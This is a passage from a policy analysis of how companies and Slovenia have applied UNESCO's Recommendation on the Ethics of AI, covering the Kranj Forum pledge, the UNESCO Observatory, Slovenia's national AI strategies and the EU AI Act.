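Companies report strategies and committees much more often than the checks that the signatories called an ethical minimum. Some companies may assess their systems without saying so, but outsiders cannot hold them to account for work they keep private.

About 13% of companies say they follow a governance framework. (The report also gives 28.7%, but this looks like a misprint, because the next sentence puts the share that follow none at nearly nine in ten.) Of the companies that follow a framework, 53% cite the EU AI Act, although nearly half of those companies operate outside the EU. The next most cited are an American risk management standard (12%) and the ISO/IEC technical standards (10%). The Recommendation was one of the options but did not reach the top three, so at most about 40 of the 2,972 companies can have cited it. The foundation and UNESCO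 concluded that companies are much more likely to follow a framework with legal force, which supports the doubts that Marsh raised at Kranj.

None of this tests the pledge directly, because the researchers published results by sector and region, so the eight signatories cannot be compared with other companies or with their own conduct before 2024. Telefónica is the only signatory among the report's case studies. Its board approved AI principles in 2024, and the company has "Responsible AI Champions" in its business units and built a tool to measure the carbon footprint of its AI systems. Telefónica supplied most of this information, and the foundation did not independently verify it. It is also unclear whether Telefónica would have done less without the pledge, particularly as the EU AI Act applies to it.

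### The UNESCO Observatory

UNESCO presented the Observatory on the first afternoon with David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, and Reinhard Scholl of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies. They were still building it, and planned to include research on AI governance as well as the country assessments. ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024* describes the Observatory as a way for countries to learn from each other.

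The site has grown. According to MDIA, Malta's digital innovation authority, it has country profiles and statistics on reported AI incidents, national strategies, private investment and patents. It also has an AI Ethics and Governance Lab, where experts publish research and policy recommendations. Werner (2024) reported in *Global AI Ethics Observatory Expands to Drive Inclusive Governance Frameworks Worldwide* that by November 2024 the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation had joined as a partner and more than 55 countries were involved in the readiness assessment.

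New country reports are still appearing. The Hariri Foundation's *AI Reports Observatory* lists Ghana and Ukraine among the published cases. India launched its report at its 2026 AI summit, with support from the McGovern Foundation, according to CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit*.

UNESCO said at the time of the Forum that more than 50 countries were working on the Recommendation, and its 2026 report with the Thomson Reuters Foundation puts the number at more than 70. These totals include countries that have only started, so the Observatory is more useful for judging progress. Anyone can read the reports on it and check whether a government later did what its roadmap proposed.

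UNESCO had also announced that it would launch AI Ethics Experts Without Borders, a network of specialists to help governments apply the Recommendation. The ministry did not mention a launch in its accounts of the Forum. There is much less public evidence of the network's work than of the Observatory's.

### Kranj among the Global Forums

| Forum | Date | A main result |
|---|---|---|
| Prague | December 2022 | UNESCO launched the RAM and the EIA |
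| Kranj | February 2024 | Eight signatories made their pledge, and UNESCO presented the Observatory |
| Bangkok | June 2025 | Researchers presented 36 papers at a workshop run by UNESCO and IRCAI |
| Riyadh | September 2026 | The hosts and UNESCO issued a joint statement on international cooperation |

Kranj was the only one of the four forums whose best-known result came from companies. The Riyadh forum shifted the emphasis back to governments. More than 60 ministers and international representatives attended, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia, UNESCO, ICAIRE Call for Stronger International Cooperation on AI Ethics* (2026). Abdullah Alghamdi, the head of Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority, who had met Stojmenova Duh at Brdo, co-chaired a closed ministerial meeting. UNESCO's deputy director-general, Åsa Regnér, said that "governance struggles to keep pace" with AI, according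 to Xinhua.

Saudi Arabia also gave its UNESCO-affiliated centre a more visible role than Slovenia had given IRCAI. The International Center for AI Research and Ethics in Riyadh, a Category 2 centre like IRCAI, issued the joint statement with UNESCO and the Saudi government.

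## How Slovenia has applied the Recommendation at home

Slovenia adopted its first national AI programme, NPAI 2025, six months before UNESCO adopted the Recommendation. NPAI 2025 therefore could not have been designed to implement the Recommendation, although it did include objectives on ethics and public trust. Its successor, NSAI 2030, followed in March 2026 and describes Slovenia as "actively engaged" in implementing the Recommendation. So far, there is more evidence of plans and preparation than of results.

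### How the first programme did

The Government of Slovenia's *Nacionalni program spodbujanja razvoja in uporabe umetne inteligence v Republiki Sloveniji*, dated 27 May 2021, set ten strategic objectives, with 69 measures and 86 indicators. Four years later the cohesion ministry paid a consultancy, Cedars, to check how many of the indicators Slovenia had met. *Študija o podpori uvajanju umetne inteligence v gospodarstvo, javno upravo in družbo* (Čufer Klep, Terzić and Vincekovič, 2025) counted 28, using data from the Ministry of Digital Transformation.

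| Strategic objective | Indicators met |
|---|---|
| Links between organisations working on AI | 5 of 5 |
| Education and skills | 8 of 15 |
| Research and innovation | 1 of 8 |
| AI systems in business, government and society | 1 of 18 |
| Technical infrastructure | 3 of 11 |
| Security | 2 of 5 |
| Public trust | 3 of 7 |
| Legal and ethical framework | 1 of 7 |
| International cooperation | 2 of 7 |
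| A national AI observatory | 2 of 3 |

The study found that only the first objective was fully met. Slovenia did badly on the legal and ethical framework, the objective closest to the Recommendation. However, the study predates the law to implement the EU AI Act, which the National Assembly passed three months later, in October 2025.

The evaluators thought that Slovenia had made much more progress than the indicators showed. The share of companies using AI rose from 11.4% in 2023 to 20.9% in 2024, well above the EU average of 13.5%. The public sector was slower, with 11 AI systems in 2025, including pilots and systems in development, against an EU average of 27. However, these figures measure how much AI Slovenians use, not whether Slovenia follows the Recommendation.

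The indicators could also overstate progress. Slovenia met two of the three indicators for a national AI observatory, but in NSAI 2030 the government still plans to establish one.

In *NSAI 2030*, the Government of Slovenia explains that the programme had no central coordination and no unified monitoring system. Ministries worked largely on their own, with separate indicators and data sources, so the government could not clearly assess the effects or fix problems in time. This explanation closely follows what Čufer Klep and her colleagues found, and it is credible partly because it is unflattering to the government.

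The OECD's *Artificial intelligence in government* similarly praises the design of NPAI 2025, including its goals, funding and monitoring arrangements, but finds that Slovenia "has struggled at times" to coordinate and carry out its plans. Slovenia's score on the OECD's measure of how well governments are prepared to use AI rose from 0.57 in 2023 to 0.63 in 2025, but the average rose faster, from 0.54 to 0.64. NPAI 2025 was well designed and still had mixed results, so the quality of NSAI 2030 as a document is weak evidence that Slovenia will carry it out.

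### The readiness assessment

Slovenia was already applying the RAM, UNESCO's readiness questionnaire, in February 2024, according to the Government of Slovenia (2024). Work on the assessment "intensified" in August 2025, according to the government's timeline for NSAI 2030. The details given for that month cover only consultations on the strategy, so it is unclear who was working on the assessment or how far they had got.

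Elsewhere in NSAI 2030, the government wrote that UNESCO "is developing" the RAM and that the tool "will enable" Slovenia to identify gaps. UNESCO had published the RAM in 2023, as the government's footnote shows. The government seems to have had no RAM results when it wrote that passage. Its overview of AI in Slovenia draws on EU statistics, opinion surveys and an index by the consultancy Oxford Insights, but not on the RAM.

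Neither UNESCO nor the government appears to have published a report on Slovenia by early December 2026. Slovenia would probably have to answer the budget question by saying that NSAI 2030 leaves the amounts to later documents. It could answer the question on evaluation by citing the Cedars study of NPAI 2025.

It would have been better to finish the assessment before writing the strategy. Its findings could still help the ministries that have to turn the strategy into specific measures, particularly if the results come with UNESCO's usual roadmap.

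### The national report on implementation

NSAI 2030 also states that Slovenia has prepared a national report on how it implements the Recommendation. The report was probably a reply to a questionnaire in which UNESCO asked its member states to compare their policies with the Recommendation, describe good practice and identify the difficulties they had met. Estonia's culture ministry has a 38-page copy of the questionnaire.

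Slovenia's report does not appear to be public. According to the government's one-sentence summary, it covers education programmes, guidelines for the public sector and stronger public engagement. The summary mentions no difficulties, although the report itself may.

Independent evidence supports some of this. The OECD found that Slovenia had issued guidance to public servants on generative AI, covering data protection, human oversight, transparency and intellectual property. The state's Administrative Academy offers a course on the ethics and responsible use of AI, and another on ChatGPT that is among its most popular.

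The government also consulted widely on NSAI 2030, as it emphasised when presenting the document to the press (Government of Slovenia, 2026). It ran an open online survey, invited researchers, businesses and NGOs to a consultation at Brdo in September 2025, and opened the draft to public comment for 30 days that November. Survey respondents wanted more emphasis on ethics, safety, technological sovereignty and the Slovenian language.

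All of this is in line with the Recommendation, which asks governments to train officials and involve the public. It is much harder to show that Slovenia did it because of the Recommendation. Many governments wrote rules for their staff after ChatGPT became popular, and Slovenia would probably have done so without the Recommendation.

### What NSAI 2030 takes from UNESCO

The strategy treats the Recommendation partly as a matter of foreign policy. The government presents the Kranj Forum as proof that Slovenia can organise high-level events, and wants a leading role in selected international initiatives, including the Recommendation. The government also acknowledges that Slovenia has little money and few staff for this work, that its ministries do not coordinate well, and that it has no permanent experts at key organisations.

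The government says Slovenia puts four main principles from the Recommendation into practice: human dignity, non-discrimination and fairness, environmental sustainability, and the inclusion of everyone in digital development. These principles are so broad that almost any European AI strategy would satisfy them. The ministry responsible for the information society coordinates the implementation.

The commitments are easier to judge in the list of measures. Five of them concern ethics and regulation:

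| Measure | Framework it refers to | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1 National system for applying the EU AI Act | EU AI Act | In place by 2026 |
| 5.2 National Council for AI Ethics | Slovenia's law implementing the EU AI Act | Established in 2026 |
| 5.3 Assessment of effects on fundamental rights | EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's method | National guidelines by 2027 |
| 5.4 Ethical codes and technical guidelines | UNESCO, OECD and EU principles | A count of sector codes by 2030 |
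| 5.5 Help with compliance | EU AI Act | Counts of guidelines, events and organisations advised |

Only measure 5.4 mentions UNESCO. None of the five measures gives IRCAI a task, although the government calls the centre one of Slovenia's greatest international achievements in AI.

### Impact assessment as an example

Impact assessment is a good test of how Slovenia has applied the Recommendation, because the Recommendation asks for it in some detail and UNESCO has published a tool for it, the Ethical Impact Assessment (EIA).

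In the main text of NSAI 2030, the government promises that its procedures for assessing impact will draw on advice from both UNESCO and the Council of Europe, which seems to give the two organisations equal weight. According to the appendix on how it prepared the strategy, however, the government used the Council of Europe's method as a reference, alongside an American risk management framework, and added UNESCO's principles as a complement.

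Under measure 5.3, ministries are to apply Article 27 of the EU AI Act, which requires public bodies and some companies to assess effects on fundamental rights before they use certain high-risk systems. Ministries are to follow the Council of Europe's guidelines in doing so. Unlike earlier measures, this one does not refer to UNESCO. Its targets are fairly demanding: national guidelines by 2027, a count of completed assessments by 2030, and full compliance for high-risk systems in the public sector.

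Measure 5.4, which covers codes of conduct and guidelines, again refers to UNESCO's principles. The government will track the number of codes, the number of organisations that adopt a voluntary ethical framework, and the share of people who know the principles. It will also track how many new public AI systems went through safety testing, a more useful figure. A ministry could still do well on most of these indicators without assessing any system against the Recommendation.

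This matters less for high-risk systems, because the Council of Europe's method overlaps with the EIA. Both include checking whether AI is suitable for the task and involving the people it will affect. A ministry that used the Council's method properly would address most of UNESCO's concerns about rights.

The gap is larger for other systems, like a municipal chatbot that answers questions about rubbish collection. Article 27 would not normally apply, but under the EIA the municipality would still have to explain why it needed AI, whether a simpler option would do, and who might be left out, such as older residents or speakers of Hungarian or Italian. Officials could answer these questions in an afternoon, and might well avoid paying for an unnecessary system.

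The government also plans to measure progress on the whole strategy with indicators that follow OECD and European Commission methods, so that Slovenia can compare itself with other countries. This is reasonable, but it means that even the full review planned for 2028 may not show whether Slovenia is following the Recommendation.

### Whether European law already does the work

Binding European law arguably already puts the Recommendation into effect. The EU AI Act bans social scoring and requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Slovenia's implementing law, in force since November 2025, sets fines and assigns market supervision to five authorities: the communications agency AKOS, the Information Commissioner, the Insurance Supervision Agency, the central bank and the Market Inspectorate.

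The government evidently prefers this approach, as it wrote in NSAI 2030 that national mechanisms should support the European rules without creating parallel obligations. The digital ministry has also helped pay for work on technical standards, including the report *Seznam relevantnih EU in mednarodnih standardov in predlog za pripravo nacionalnih standardov* (Škrjanc and Škrjanc, 2025). The OECD's account of Slovenia's safeguards covers EU law, the OECD's own principles, the Council of Europe's method and the American framework, but leaves out UNESCO.

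There is a good practical case for this. A small country has few officials who understand AI, and a second set of forms would take up their time. Unlike the Recommendation, the EU AI Act also carries fines.

The Recommendation covers much that the Act does not. Its preamble recognises that AI affects the environment, education, culture and human thinking, and its policy chapters advise governments on the first three (UNESCO, 2021). The Act mainly regulates the sale and use of AI systems. It gives governments no guidance on teaching children about AI or keeping a small language in use. It also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, while the Recommendation has no such exemption. Slovenia's government promises in NSAI 2030 to respect human rights and require human oversight even where parts of the Act do not apply.

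Language is central to Slovenia's NSAI 2030, in which the government warns that the language, the nation and the state could disappear if AI neglects Slovenian. A consortium led by the University of Ljubljana is developing GaMS, a large language model for Slovenian. The environment ministry is responsible for making AI infrastructure more energy-efficient, and one indicator is the average carbon footprint. The government also plans more training for older people and vulnerable groups.

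But the government justifies these policies mostly by citing national identity, sovereignty and its existing climate and digital plans. The policies are consistent with the Recommendation, though Slovenia would probably have adopted most of them without it.

The first argument is right about what drives Slovenian policy, at least for high-risk systems. The second is right that the law leaves gaps, but that is not evidence that the Recommendation is filling them. The government could easily start to fill these gaps through the national guidelines on impact assessment, due by 2027. It could add a few of UNESCO's questions on the environment, culture and alternatives to AI, and offer a short version for systems outside the high-risk category.

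### The position in late 2026

The government had hoped to adopt NSAI 2030 on 22 January 2026. It did so on 5 March, according to the Government of Slovenia's *193rd regular session of the Government of the Republic of Slovenia* (2026). The delay left no gap between the two because the government had extended NPAI 2025 to June.

Under the strategy, the government had nine months to prepare a first action plan, so it was due on 5 December 2026. The plan matters more than the strategy because it is supposed to set out who does what, by when and with what money. The evaluators of NPAI 2025 had recommended separate action plans like this one. The government does not appear to have published an action plan by the deadline, though officials may have a draft.

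The National Council for AI Ethics is also due in 2026. It would be the clearest Slovenian counterpart to the national ethics commissions that UNESCO asks about in the RAM. The OECD reports that the government opened a public call for nominations, but it is unclear whether the government has since appointed anyone. The council's powers are also a little uncertain. The main text of NSAI 2030 describes an "advisory and oversight body" that monitors whether systems comply with ethical principles, while measure 5.2 and the OECD describe only an advisory one. If the council is only advisory, it can publish a critical opinion about a ministry's system but cannot make the ministry stop using that system.

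Slovenia's new government, led by Janez Janša, set up a 48-member Strategic Council for AI and Digitalisation on 12 November 2026 to advise the prime minister, according to Reporter's *To je ekipa, ki bo Janši svetovala o umetni inteligenci in digitalizaciji* (2026). The council first met on 20 November, at Brdo. Its chair, Mark Boris Andrijanič, expects a first package of measures by early March 2027, according to Primorske novice's *Janša* (2026). Its six working groups cover digital government, digital health, schools, cybersecurity, AI in the economy and the business environment. None is specifically about ethics, although the council will also do preparatory work for new laws on AI.

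It is unclear whether this body will replace the AI Council planned in NSAI 2030 or exist alongside it. The planned council was to be independent, include trade unions and civil society, and publish most of its work. Janša also wants to amend the digital transformation strategy that the previous government adopted, because he thinks AI has made it out of date. He probably meant Digital Slovenia 2030, the broader strategy on which NSAI 2030 builds. Primorske novice's report of the meeting does not mention NSAI 2030, its action plan or the ethics council.

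Janša's public remarks suggest a change of emphasis more than a break. At Brdo he cited the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's warning that AI could become smarter than people within ten years, and said this raised questions about regulation as well as prosperity. Before an informal EU summit in Dublin, he said regulation should be reasonable so that Europe does not lose its competitive advantages, Siol reported in *Slovenija po Janševih besedah za razumno regulacijo umetne inteligence*.

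The EU AI Act binds Slovenia whoever is in power, and only the EU can change it. The new government could, however, abandon the readiness assessment or the voluntary codes without repealing any law.
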